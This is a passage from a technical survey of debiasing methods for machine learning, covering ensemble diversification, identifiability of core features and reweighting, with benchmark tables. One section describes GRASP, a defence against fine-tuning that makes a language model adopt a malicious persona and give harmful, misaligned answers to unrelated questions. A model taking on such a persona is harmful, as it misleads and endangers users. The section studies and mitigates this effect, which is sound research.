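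They also used the standard versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, which include some bias-conflicting training images. The researchers chose settings either by worst-group accuracy, which requires bias labels, or by average accuracy, which doesn't. The table shows the worst-group accuracy for each method of choosing.

| Dataset and basis for choosing settings | *Learning from Failure* | JTT | DivDis |
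|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 78.0% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds, average accuracy | 44.1% | 62.5% | 81.0% |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 77.2% | 81.1% | 55.0% |
| CelebA, average accuracy | 24.4% | 40.6% | 55.0% |

DivDis's performance drops much less than that of the other methods when bias labels aren't available. Its 55.0% on CelebA is still poor, but the other methods do even worse without these labels.

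The largest test used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, and the task was to detect tumours in images from a new hospital. With about 456,000 labelled images and 600,000 unlabelled ones, DivDis scored 90.4%. The best of five other methods that use unlabelled data scored 86.7%.

### D-BAT's experiments

Pagliardini and colleagues trained two models on each of six datasets and reported the one with the higher validation accuracy. The unlabelled images came from the same distribution as the test images in some tests and from a different one in others. For the coloured digits, for example, the models were trained and tested on 0 to 4, while the unlabelled images showed 5 to 9 in random colours.

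| Dataset | Vanilla, same distribution | D-BAT, same distribution | Vanilla, different distribution | D-BAT, different distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digits with clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digits with vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
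| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

The first three datasets have no bias-conflicting training images, and D-BAT greatly improves accuracy on most of them. Its gain on the vehicle images shrinks from 23 points to 8 when the unlabelled images show frogs, cats and other objects instead of cars and trucks. D-BAT has almost no effect on Office-Home, which contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in several styles. The Waterbirds figures are averages, so they are weak evidence about accuracy on the worst group.

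### Each method suits a different mix of unlabelled data

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested DivDis and D-BAT using each method's published code. The study varied how often the bias feature matched the label in the unlabelled data. It also assumed that someone would always choose the best available predictor, so the results show whether training produced a good predictor at all.

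To see why the match rate matters, suppose one predictor recognizes birds perfectly and the other recognizes backgrounds perfectly. Both methods are meant to find this pair. The table shows the penalty each method gives the pair if the classes are equally common. The D-BAT figures assume both predictors are 99% confident in every answer.

| Match rate in unlabelled data | Mutual information (DivDis) | Disagreement penalty (D-BAT) |
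|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 0.02 |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.97 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 2.95 |

DivDis does not penalize the right pair when the match rate is 50%, but penalizes it most heavily when every unlabelled image is bias-conflicting. D-BAT's penalty is lowest then and grows as the match rate rises.

Benoit's group proved this for a simple example in which the inputs are points in a square. The true label depends on whether a point is in the left or right half, and the bias feature is whether it is in the upper or lower half. The training points all lie in the upper left and lower right, so either feature predicts their labels. The first predictor uses the bias feature, and each method then trains a second linear predictor. To isolate the effect of the penalty, they used a version of DivDis that trains its predictors in sequence, as D-BAT does.

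At a match rate of 0%, D-BAT finds the true rule. DivDis finds a diagonal boundary that gets all the points in the training corners right but only half the points in the other two, so its accuracy over the whole square is 75%. At a match rate of 25%, DivDis's boundary has turned towards the true one and its accuracy is about 83%. At 50%, DivDis finds the true rule, while D-BAT finds the opposite of the first predictor and gets every training point wrong, because its penalty becomes infinite if two fully confident predictors agree on even one unlabelled example. When Benoit and colleagues trained real classifiers on these points, D-BAT's boundary moved gradually towards the reversed rule as the match rate rose.

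The same pattern appeared in digits stacked with photographs of vehicles. D-BAT was most accurate at a match rate of 0% and DivDis at 50%, and each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other rates. As the match rate rose above 50%, the unlabelled data became more like the training data and both methods approached chance. Adjusting the strength of the penalty didn't make up for an unsuitable match rate.

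The effect was much smaller on CelebA, with hair colour as the task and gender as the bias feature:

| Match rate in unlabelled data | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 100% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method is most accurate at the rate predicted for it, but changing the rate between 0% and 50% changes accuracy by less than two points. At 0%, supposedly D-BAT's best case, DivDis is just as accurate. These are average accuracies, and the differences may be larger in the worst group.

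The theory explains only some of D-BAT's original results. When ten digits are coloured at random, the colour matches the digit only about 10% of the time, so those unlabelled images suit D-BAT. The two-class images that combine digits with clothing also pair the halves at random, but there the halves match about 50% of the time. D-BAT still scored 94.8% on them, and it is unclear why.

### The network matters as much as the penalty

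Many sets of predictors can disagree with one another without including an accurate one. Suppose there are four unlabelled photographs, all of waterbirds. One predictor answers "waterbird" for only the first and second, another for only the first and third, and another for only the first and fourth. Each pair agrees on exactly two photographs, so the predictors are fully diverse by DivDis's measure, but each is only 50% accurate. Benoit and colleagues used a construction from coding theory to prove that the same can happen with more examples. For certain values of N, such as powers of two, there can be 2N − 1 predictors on N unlabelled examples such that any two agree on at most half the examples and none is more than 50% accurate.

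A good result therefore depends on which rules the network finds easy to learn. To test this, Benoit's group trained both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, six of which are shown in the next table. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are ways to pretrain a network on unlabelled images. The Waterbirds columns give worst-group accuracy after training without bias-conflicting images, and the Office-Home columns give average accuracy.

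| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds: vanilla | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: vanilla | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
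| Vision transformer, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| Vision transformer, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

No network is best on both datasets. When the best network is replaced with the second best, DivDis drops 21 points on Waterbirds and D-BAT drops more than 10. A network's accuracy on ImageNet also doesn't reliably predict how well it will work with these methods, since the MAE transformer was the most accurate on ImageNet. Without pretraining, both methods fail. On Office-Home, the choice of network matters far more than the choice between these methods and ordinary training.

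DivDis's best score here, 70.5%, is below the 82.4% that Lee's group reported. Benoit and colleagues used a different version of Waterbirds and turned off DivDis's usual random data augmentation so that both methods would train under the same conditions.

When D-BAT and DivDis fail, the second predictor can still pick up a rule that other networks can learn easily, but it is the wrong rule. Benoit's group used each method's predictors to label new CIFAR-10 images, then trained pairs of fresh networks on those labels. The two networks in a pair agreed on 81% to 82% of other images, about as often as networks trained on the true labels (83%) and much more often than networks trained on partly random labels (63%). Yet the predictors' accuracy on the true task was only 60.1% for D-BAT and 57.3% for DivDis.

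The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and found two misleading labellings of the images, one that a simple multilayer network learns easily and one that a ResNet-18 learns easily. They kept only the training images on which both labellings matched the true one. They then chose unlabelled images on which one misleading labelling was always wrong and the other was right half the time, and trained D-BAT:

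| Labelling that is always wrong on the unlabelled data | Multilayer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one the multilayer network prefers | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one the ResNet-18 prefers | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT works when the unlabelled data contradict what its first model has learned. That model may have learned something other than the background, so knowing how often the background matches the bird isn't enough to be sure that a dataset suits D-BAT. The experiment didn't include DivDis.

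### Why more predictors did not help

Training more predictors did not improve accuracy when Benoit's group tried it with the second-best network for each method, although a larger collection should be more likely to include the right rule. On Waterbirds, D-BAT's best worst-group accuracy stayed at 57.1% as the number of predictors rose from two to five, and the third, fourth and fifth predictors each scored about 45%. DivDis fell from 49.4% to 48.4% on Waterbirds and from 55.9% to 53.1% on Office-Home. It also got worse in tests with up to 64 heads. Preliminary checks suggested that the penalty no longer trained the heads well because it averages over so many pairs.

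This may be partly because Waterbirds has one dominant bias feature, so a second predictor is enough if it learns the bird. If the second predictor learns something else, nothing directs the third towards the bird. More models did help on Teney's four-part collages, but those had four separate features to find.

More predictors can still help when the user averages their predictions instead of choosing one predictor. In tests with up to five models, Pagliardini and colleagues found that averaging D-BAT models worked better than averaging vanilla models on both Waterbirds and Office-Home.

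### Later fixes

Benoit's group suggested combining the two penalties according to an estimate of the match rate. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, took a different route. Their method, ACE, makes two heads disagree on only some of the unlabelled images. The user gives a lower bound on how often the two rules should disagree, and ACE repeats two steps:

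1. Find the images that the heads are already most likely to label (0, 1), and those they are most likely to label (1, 0). The lower bound determines how many to take.
2. Train the heads to give those answers confidently, while still fitting the labelled data.

The heads can agree on the remaining images. If the bound is no higher than the true rate of disagreement, the right pair of rules has the lowest possible loss. DivDis guarantees this only when the two rules are independent on the unlabelled data, and D-BAT only when they always disagree.

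Daniels and colleagues tested DivDis, D-BAT and ACE on six datasets at several rates of disagreement. DivDis had its best results when the rules disagreed on half the images, and D-BAT had its best when they disagreed on all of them, as Benoit's group had found. ACE with a bound of 0.5 beat both at rates of 50% and above but did badly below that. With a bound of 0.1, ACE was the best method at a rate of 10%, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose.

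On the standard Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy was 70.9% for ACE with a bound of 0.5, 67.7% for DivDis, 51.1% for a vanilla model and 33.1% for D-BAT. The gap between ACE and DivDis is smaller than the variation between DivDis's runs. D-BAT's average accuracy rose from 60.2% to 89.6% when its first model was trained on background labels. Without those labels, the first model had probably learned a mixture of bird and background, and training a second model to disagree with a mixture doesn't isolate the bird.

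The user still has to choose ACE's lower bound. Daniels and colleagues propose raising it until the validation loss gets noticeably worse, which needs no target labels. This worked very well on synthetic images and moderately well on real ones, but they used the true rates and test results to decide how much worse counted as noticeable. They also concede that the heads may learn to disagree about something irrelevant to the task.

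In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) removed the need for a separate unlabelled set by applying D-BAT's penalty to the training images, with more weight on images that are hard for the models to classify. To save computation, they compared one random pair of models per batch and trained only the last two layers.

Rubinstein and colleagues trained five models on ImageNet, averaged their predictions and tested them on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. Their method scored 43.0%, against 37.9% for a single model, 37.8% for D-BAT and 36.3% for DivDis. With D-BAT and DivDis, the five models barely differed, giving an average of 1.04 distinct answers per image on slightly corrupted photographs. But Rubinstein's group trained the D-BAT models simultaneously on frozen features, whereas Pagliardini's group had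 switched to training them in sequence because simultaneous training was unstable.

More diversity isn't always better. One version of the new method was tuned to detect corrupted images. Its five models gave five different answers even on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so at most one of them could be right.

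## What each method must know about the bias

Every method described so far uses something that a biased training set doesn't supply, as listed in the table. An environment is a part of the data collected under its own conditions, such as the scans from one hospital. A dash means the method has no special requirement for model selection, although users still have to choose settings such as training length.

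| Method | What stands for the bias | Independence imposed | Needed for training | Needed for model selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEX | A texture detector | Linear, marginal | Assumption that the bias is texture | – |
| Controllable feature whitening | A network trained on bias labels | Linear, between marginal and conditional | Bias labels | – |
| NSF, CHORD | Examples that look untypical of their class | None directly; they shrink group differences or reweight | Class-labelled validation data and a strong bias | Class labels |
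| ReBias | A network that sees only patches or single frames | Marginal | An architecture that detects little except the bias | – |
| CMID | A simple model trained on the task | Conditional | Assumption that the bias is simple | Usually bias labels |
| Classifier orthogonalization | A model that uses only the bias feature | Conditional | Bias labels, balanced data or two environments | – |
| Product of experts | A model given misleading features | Conditional | Knowledge of those features | – |
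| Gradient penalty | The other models in a collection | Orthogonal input gradients | Nothing extra | Labelled data from other conditions, or an expert |
| DeFI | A teacher that predicts from the protected attribute | Orthogonal attributions | Bias labels | Bias labels |
| CosFairNet | A network trained mostly on easy examples | Dissimilar weights in later layers | Assumption that easy examples are bias-aligned | – |
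| UBNet | The last layer of a vanilla model | Orthogonal weights across depths | Assumption that the last layer relies most on the bias | – |
| SITAR | Latent dimensions that correlate with the label | None; it lowers sensitivity | Assumption that the bias correlates most with the label | Bias labels in one Waterbirds test |
| DivDis | Another head | Marginal, on unlabelled data | Unlabelled target data | A few target labels, or inspection |
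| D-BAT | A vanilla model | Disagreement | Unlabelled target data | Validation accuracy |
| ACE | Another head | Disagreement on some images | Unlabelled target data and a minimum disagreement rate | A way to choose a head |

Some methods use information about the bias in training and again in tuning. DeFI, for example, needs protected-attribute labels in both the training and validation sets, because Du and colleagues chose the strengths of its two penalties by weighing accuracy against fairness on validation data.

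### When two features are interchangeable

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, split evenly between two classes. Two yes-or-no features, A and B, each match the label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent within each class.

| | B matches the label | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A matches the label | 810 | 90 |
| A does not | 90 | 10 |

Swapping the names A and B leaves the table unchanged. A rule that drops B based on these data is right if B is the background and A is the bird. If the roles are reversed, the data are the same, so the rule still drops B and is wrong. A rule that chooses at random which one to drop is right half the time.

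Using both features doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the bias feature becomes random in deployment, while the core feature still matches the label 90% of the time. The two features then agree on half the examples, where following them is right 90% of the time. On the other half, following A is right 90% of the time if A is the core feature and 10% if B is. The best guaranteed accuracy on that half is therefore 50%, which gives 70% overall. Someone who knew which feature to keep could get 90%.

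Features don't have to be equally predictive for this problem to arise. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, describe data from two environments, pooled without a record of which example came from which. Feature 1 matches the label 75% of the time and feature 2 matches it 85% of the time. Two different processes could have produced these data:

- Feature 1 is the core feature and matches the label 75% of the time everywhere. Feature 2 matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
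- Feature 2 is the core feature and matches the label 85% of the time everywhere. Feature 1 matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

The pooled data are identical in both cases. Lin's group also proved more generally that, for any distribution of inputs and labels in their setting, another process with different core features produces the same distribution.

They then built both cases with coloured digits. In the first, the label follows the digit's shape, and colour is the bias feature. In the second, the label follows colour, and shape is the bias feature. The test data nearly reverse the bias, with the bias feature matching the label only 10% of the time. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) aims to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every environment, and it must be given the environment each example came from. EIIL infers the environments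 from a biased model's predictions.

| Method | Accuracy when shape is the core feature | Accuracy when colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| *Learning from Failure* | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Trained on the core feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL's biased model learns colour in both cases, so EIIL does well in the first and badly in the second. Only IRM does well in both, because it has information missing from the pooled data.

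### How the methods break the tie

Each method in the first table adds a basis for choosing which of the two features to drop. With HEX, ReBias and product-of-experts training, a person decides what kind of feature is misleading and builds a model to detect it. Controllable feature whitening and DeFI use labels to identify the misleading feature. CMID assumes that it is the one a small network learns, and SITAR assumes that it is the one most correlated with the label. CMID and SITAR would therefore probably suppress colour in the second digit experiment, where colour is simple, highly predictive and the correct feature to use.

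Classifier orthogonalization removes the features of whichever model the user supplies. Xu and colleagues point out that their definition of orthogonal variables is symmetric, so the formula works equally well in both directions. In the earlier bird example, dividing by the bird model's probability instead of the background model's leaves 0.90, the probability based on the background.

The gradient penalty, DivDis and D-BAT postpone the decision until someone chooses among the trained predictors.

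Even measuring how misleading a dataset is requires deciding which feature is the bias and which is the core feature. *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring the bias feature's "unique information", which is information about the label that the core feature lacks. It is zero if adding noise to the core feature could reproduce the bias feature's relation to the label. On Waterbirds, where the user has to specify which part of the image is the bird and which is the background, the background has far more unique information than the bird, and reweighting the data sharply reduces the background's unique information. In the 75% and 85% example, the 85% feature has unique information and the other has none, whichever is the core feature. In the symmetric example, neither has any, although relying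 on the wrong one would reduce accuracy from 90% to 50%.

### How much the environments must differ

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, replaces environment labels with extra information about each example, such as when or where someone took a photograph. It learns to split the data by this information so that unreliable features show up as changes between the parts. They proved that ZIN finds the core features under two conditions, along with some technical assumptions:

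1. Once the core features are known, the extra information reveals nothing more about the label.
2. For every bias feature, some split based on the extra information changes how that feature relates to the label.

The first condition rules out splits computed from the labels and splits that, like EIIL's, can put any example in any group. It also rules out some information that looks useful. In a test on satellite data from a new continent, ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy using location but 62.5% using climate, which helps to predict land cover.

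The second condition requires varied information. On a CelebA task where smiling was the label and gender the bias feature, ZIN used annotations such as age and hair colour but not gender. With one annotation, its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as a vanilla model's. Its accuracy rose to 67.3% with seven annotations, while IRM scored 75.0% using environments based on gender. For graph data, such as molecules, *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) sets out minimal assumptions for finding core features without environment labels or extra information.

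Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, work out how different the environments have to be in a linear model with normally distributed features. The label is a weighted sum of core features plus noise, and the bias features in environment e are

x_bias = μ_e Y + noise

Here μ_e lists how strongly each bias feature follows the label in that environment. If μ_e is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the core features. A method trained on a single dataset with no recorded environments can't use variation in μ_e, so most methods in the first table need another source of information.

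Recovery is possible if the differences between the μ_e vectors span every bias dimension, except in rare cases of exact cancellation. Suppose the bias features are the background and a mark left by the camera. If the background's strength is 1, 2 and 3 in three environments but the mark's strength is always 1, the mark looks as reliable as a core feature. If the strengths are instead (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), both bias features can be distinguished from core features. With m bias dimensions, this condition requires at least m + 1 environments, although recovery can take fewer if the bias has a simpler structure.

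The amount of data needed also depends on these differences. Let d be the number of input dimensions, k the number of core dimensions, E the number of environments and γ the size of the differences between them. If the environments vary enough in every bias direction, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E γ²)

Doubling the number of environments halves this requirement, and doubling the differences between them cuts it to a quarter. In simulations, increasing γ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the proportion of core features found from 20% to 100%. In another setting, using ten times as much data raised it from 70% to 100%.

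Having enough information doesn't guarantee that a practical algorithm can use it. Zhou's group constructed problems with two environments and one core direction hidden among many features. An exhaustive search can find that direction from a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm can if a related problem of finding a sparse pattern is as hard as they assume. This is a worst-case result, and they list conditions that make the search easy, such as bias features whose correlations with the label visibly change between environments.

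Their tests on real images are weaker evidence. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74% in the "low-diversity" setting to 86% in the "high-diversity" one for IRM, and from 79% to 87% for Group DRO. But the high-diversity setting also had a weaker bias, and the vanilla model improved the most, from 68% to 84%. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from varied environments and how much from less biased data.

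### Reading the bias from a change in weights

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to find the bias without labels or environments. The researchers study fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained language model on a smaller dataset. In one known case, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers attribute this to a malicious persona shared by all the examples, which the model learns along with the coding task.

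Their method, GRASP, uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights and learns a change, ΔW, to each weight matrix. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. Find the largest component of each ΔW. Any matrix is a sum of terms of the form σuvᵀ, where v is an input pattern, u is an output pattern and σ is the term's size. GRASP keeps the patterns u and v from the largest term.
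3. Discard ΔW and fine-tune again from the original model. Before each update, replace the gradient g with g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ, which removes its component in that direction.

The first fine-tuned model acts as the biased model. The second learns through updates orthogonal to the direction in which the first changed most, so the original model's use of that direction doesn't change.

This works if the largest change is the bias. Gilligan-Lee's group make three assumptions. First, the persona pushes the weights in the same direction on every example. Second, the task has many parts, so its average push is spread about evenly over r directions. Third, the persona's push is much stronger than the task's, because the original model didn't expect the two to go together. With a for the persona's average strength and t for the task's, they prove that

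overlap with the true persona direction ≥ 1 − 2t/(a√r) − sampling error

An overlap of 1 means perfect recovery. If the task's push is one-fifth as strong as the persona's and r = 16, the lower bound on the overlap is 0.90 before sampling error. If the task's push is twice as strong as the persona's, the bound is zero, which is uninformative because the overlap can't be negative.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues state that the bound is "vacuous" when the assumptions fail, and call this an advantage because the theorem then doesn't imply that a bias has been found. However, GRASP still removes the largest component, which will include part of the task if the task dominates the weight change. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the component and using domain knowledge to decide whether to remove it.

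They also suggest checking for a gap between the largest component and the next. In the two smaller models they tested, the largest averaged 2.3 and 2.8 times the size of the second. Such a gap supports the assumption of a single dominant direction, but it can't show whether that direction is a bias or a simple task.

The table shows the main results. In the first two rows, task performance means how well the model does the harmful task in its training data, because the aim was to stop that behaviour from spreading to other topics.

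| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP | Task performance, ordinary → GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers among coherent ones | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% → 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers among coherent ones | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 → 2.28 out of 5 |
| Mostly right-leaning financial advice | Right-leaning score on other political topics | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 → 0.99 out of 5 |

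On insecure code, GRASP also did better than a version that found the persona from labelled answers. That version still gave 3.3% misaligned answers after two passes through the data. In the political experiment, GRASP only partly repaired the model, since the original model's right-leaning score was 0.336 and its financial advice scored 1.69. The researchers chose datasets on which their assumptions plausibly hold, so the experiments don't show how much damage GRASP does when those assumptions fail.

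### Removing the right feature can still hurt

Identifying the bias feature correctly doesn't guarantee that removing it will improve accuracy. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this with two core features, z₁ and z₂, and one spurious feature, s:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂

The training set has one example, with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do in such problems.

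| Model | Weights on z₁, z₂ and s | Prediction in terms of z₁ and z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Without s | 2, 0, – | 2z₁ |
| With s | 1, 0, 1 | 2z₁ + αz₂ |

The training example contains no information about z₂, so the model without s ignores it. The model with s gives z₂ an indirect weight of α, but the correct weight is 2. Removing s hurts whenever α is between 0 and 4. For example, it hurts if α = 2, where the model with s is perfect, but helps if α = −1.

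We can't tell from the training data or the relation between s and y whether removing s will help, because α affects neither when z₂ = 0. Khani and Liang prove that even a balanced dataset, in which s and y are independent, doesn't guarantee that it will. Whether it helps depends on how similarly s and y relate to the core features in the directions that the training data don't cover.

The result assumes that s keeps its relation to the core features in the test data, a milder condition than the reversed backgrounds and colours in most debiasing experiments. Khani and Liang prove that if s can change independently of those features, the model without s has the lower worst-case error.

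They found similar trade-offs in a network that predicted whether celebrities were wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. The network saw a photograph and, in one version, also received a label for earrings. Removing that label changed accuracy as follows:

| Group | With earring label | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 85.4% | 82.0% |
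| Earrings only | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 95.0% | 84.1% |

Average accuracy fell by one point, but accuracy for people wearing only earrings rose by almost 26 points. The photographs still showed the earrings, so removing the label as an explicit input did not remove every trace of the feature. Khani and Liang recovered most of the lost average accuracy by using the model with the label to annotate 50,000 unlabelled photographs, then training a model without the label on those annotations. That model's average accuracy was 83.2%.

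Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. In a second linear example, two spurious features each had a weight of 2/3, and removing one raised the other's weight to 1. DeFI's results on medical records, where reducing racial bias increased gender bias, fit this pattern.

### Deciding which correlations are a threat

Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that statistics alone can't determine which features to remove. For example, in a dataset of restaurant reviews by people who like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Reviewers in another dataset may dislike pizza, but they will probably still use "amazing" as praise.

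Eisenstein was responding to a proposal by Gardner and colleagues to treat every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. Suppose 45% of reviews praise pizza, 45% criticize sushi, 5% criticize pizza and 5% praise sushi. Then 90% of the reviews that mention pizza are positive. Balancing the four combinations removes this correlation, but "delicious" still predicts a positive review, as it should.

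A feature can also matter without being correlated with the label. Suppose half of the positive reviews say that the food "was delicious" and half that it "wasn't disappointing", while the negative reviews are split equally between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the sentiment, but together they determine it, and changing either one reverses it.

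Eisenstein concludes that people must use knowledge of the language and the task to decide which correlations are a problem for a classifier. In his example reviews, neither correlation nor the effect of changing a word distinguishes "wasn't" from "delicious". Researchers often treat negation words as a bias feature in MultiNLI, and the case for doing so depends on knowing that the task is to compare two sentences, so a word in one of them shouldn't be enough to decide the answer.

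## How the methods perform in comparative tests

Most results so far come from each method's inventors, who choose the datasets and know best how to tune their own method. Comparisons on common benchmarks help check these results, but they cover only a few of the independence methods, and some of their figures come from older papers.

### One table, three sets of experiments

Cho and colleagues compared controllable feature whitening with other methods on bFFHQ, the face dataset in which gender predicts age, and on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Corrupted CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and each kind usually has its own type of damage, such as Gaussian blur for dogs.

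Most of the figures for the competing methods match those in two earlier papers. The figures for HEX, ReBias and the reweighting method LfF match those in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which is by a different group from the one behind DivDis. The figures for the vanilla model and the augmentation method SelecMix match those in *SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The percentages in the column headings are the shares of bias-conflicting training images.

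| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | bFFHQ, 0.5% | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 23.3% | 42.0% | 56.2% | Hwang and colleagues |
| HEX | 13.9% | 16.0% | 52.8% | Lee and colleagues |
| ReBias | 22.3% | 43.4% | 59.5% | Lee and colleagues |
| LfF | 28.6% | 50.3% | 62.2% | Lee and colleagues |
| SelecMix with LfF, no bias labels | 39.4% | 57.0% | 70.8% | Hwang and colleagues |
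| Whitening, vanilla encoder | 32.1% | 53.1% | 79.8% | Cho and colleagues |
| Whitening, SelecMix encoder | 42.5% | 59.1% | 82.8% | Cho and colleagues |

The CIFAR-10 columns give accuracy on unbiased test images, and the bFFHQ column gives accuracy on bias-conflicting faces only. Whitening is the only method in the table that uses bias labels.

Combining results from different sources overstates ReBias's gain on bFFHQ. ReBias scored 59.5% in Lee's experiments, which is 3.3 points above the vanilla model in Hwang's experiments but only 2.6 points above Lee's own vanilla model, which scored 56.9%. When Hwang's group ran ReBias, it scored 56.8%, only 0.6 points above their vanilla model.

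The HEX figures all come from one set of runs. Hwang and colleagues also copied these figures, as did *Learning Decomposable and Debiased Representations via Attribute-Centric Information Bottlenecks* (2024). HEX gains only two points when the share of bias-conflicting images rises tenfold, while the vanilla model gains almost 19. HEX's training may have gone wrong in some more basic way, so the figures are weak evidence of how well it removes bias.

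### ReBias needs a biased network that fits the bias

ReBias did much better on another version of coloured digits, in which the digit itself has the misleading colour. With 0.5% bias-conflicting images, Lee's group measured 70.5% for ReBias and 35.2% for a vanilla model, and Hwang's group measured 71.4% and 35.7%. In both papers ReBias beat every other method, including the one each paper introduced.

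Hwang and colleagues attribute this to how well BagNet, the patch-based biased network, detects colour and texture. BagNet is less suited to detecting gender in a photograph of a face, because gender shows in the shape of the face and the length of the hair. Wrinkles, a sign of age, fit inside a small patch, so BagNet may learn some of the core feature, age, and fail the precision condition.

The match on Corrupted CIFAR-10 is partial. Noise and pixelation are visible in a small patch, but a dark patch could come from a darkened picture or a dark object. With 1% bias-conflicting images, ReBias was no better than a vanilla model in Lee's or Hwang's experiments, and *Learning Decomposable and Debiased Representations via Attribute-Centric Information Bottlenecks* found it 1.8 points worse. With 5%, it gained 4.0 points in Lee's experiments and 2.0 in Hwang's. On Bahng's digits, by contrast,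 ReBias helped most when bias-conflicting images were rarest.

These scores may be somewhat optimistic because Hwang and colleagues report each method's best test accuracy, a practice they say they took from earlier papers. They also kept the competing methods' default settings, which may have put ReBias at a disadvantage.

### LfF and SelecMix: using the biased model to choose examples

LfF and SelecMix also train a biased model, but they use it to find or create bias-conflicting examples and don't require the new predictor to be independent of it.

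LfF, the method from *Learning from Failure*, trains two networks side by side. For the biased network, it multiplies each example's usual gradient by p^0.7, where p is the network's probability for the correct class. An example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network gives each example the weight

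biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + second network's loss)

Suppose the second network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5. If the biased network gives that class 0.99, the example's weight is 0.014. If the biased network gives it 0.1, the weight is 0.77, more than 50 times as much.

The bFFHQ training set has only 96 bias-conflicting faces among 19,200, and a network can memorize them no matter how heavily they are weighted. Lee and colleagues tested how much variety matters on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 33.1% when half of every batch came from a pool of 442 bias-conflicting images, and 36.7% when only 1% of every batch was bias-conflicting but the pool held 2,242 images. Their method swaps bias features between images inside the network to create new combinations.

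SelecMix creates new combinations by blending pictures. Its biased model measures how similar two images' bias features are, and the method then chooses one of two kinds of pair:

- **Same label, least similar bias features.** A waterbird on water might be paired with a waterbird on land.
- **Different labels, most similar bias features.** A waterbird on water might be paired with a landbird on water.

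In each example, the second picture is bias-conflicting. It has at least half the weight in the blend and provides the label, so the network trains on many variations of a few rare pictures.

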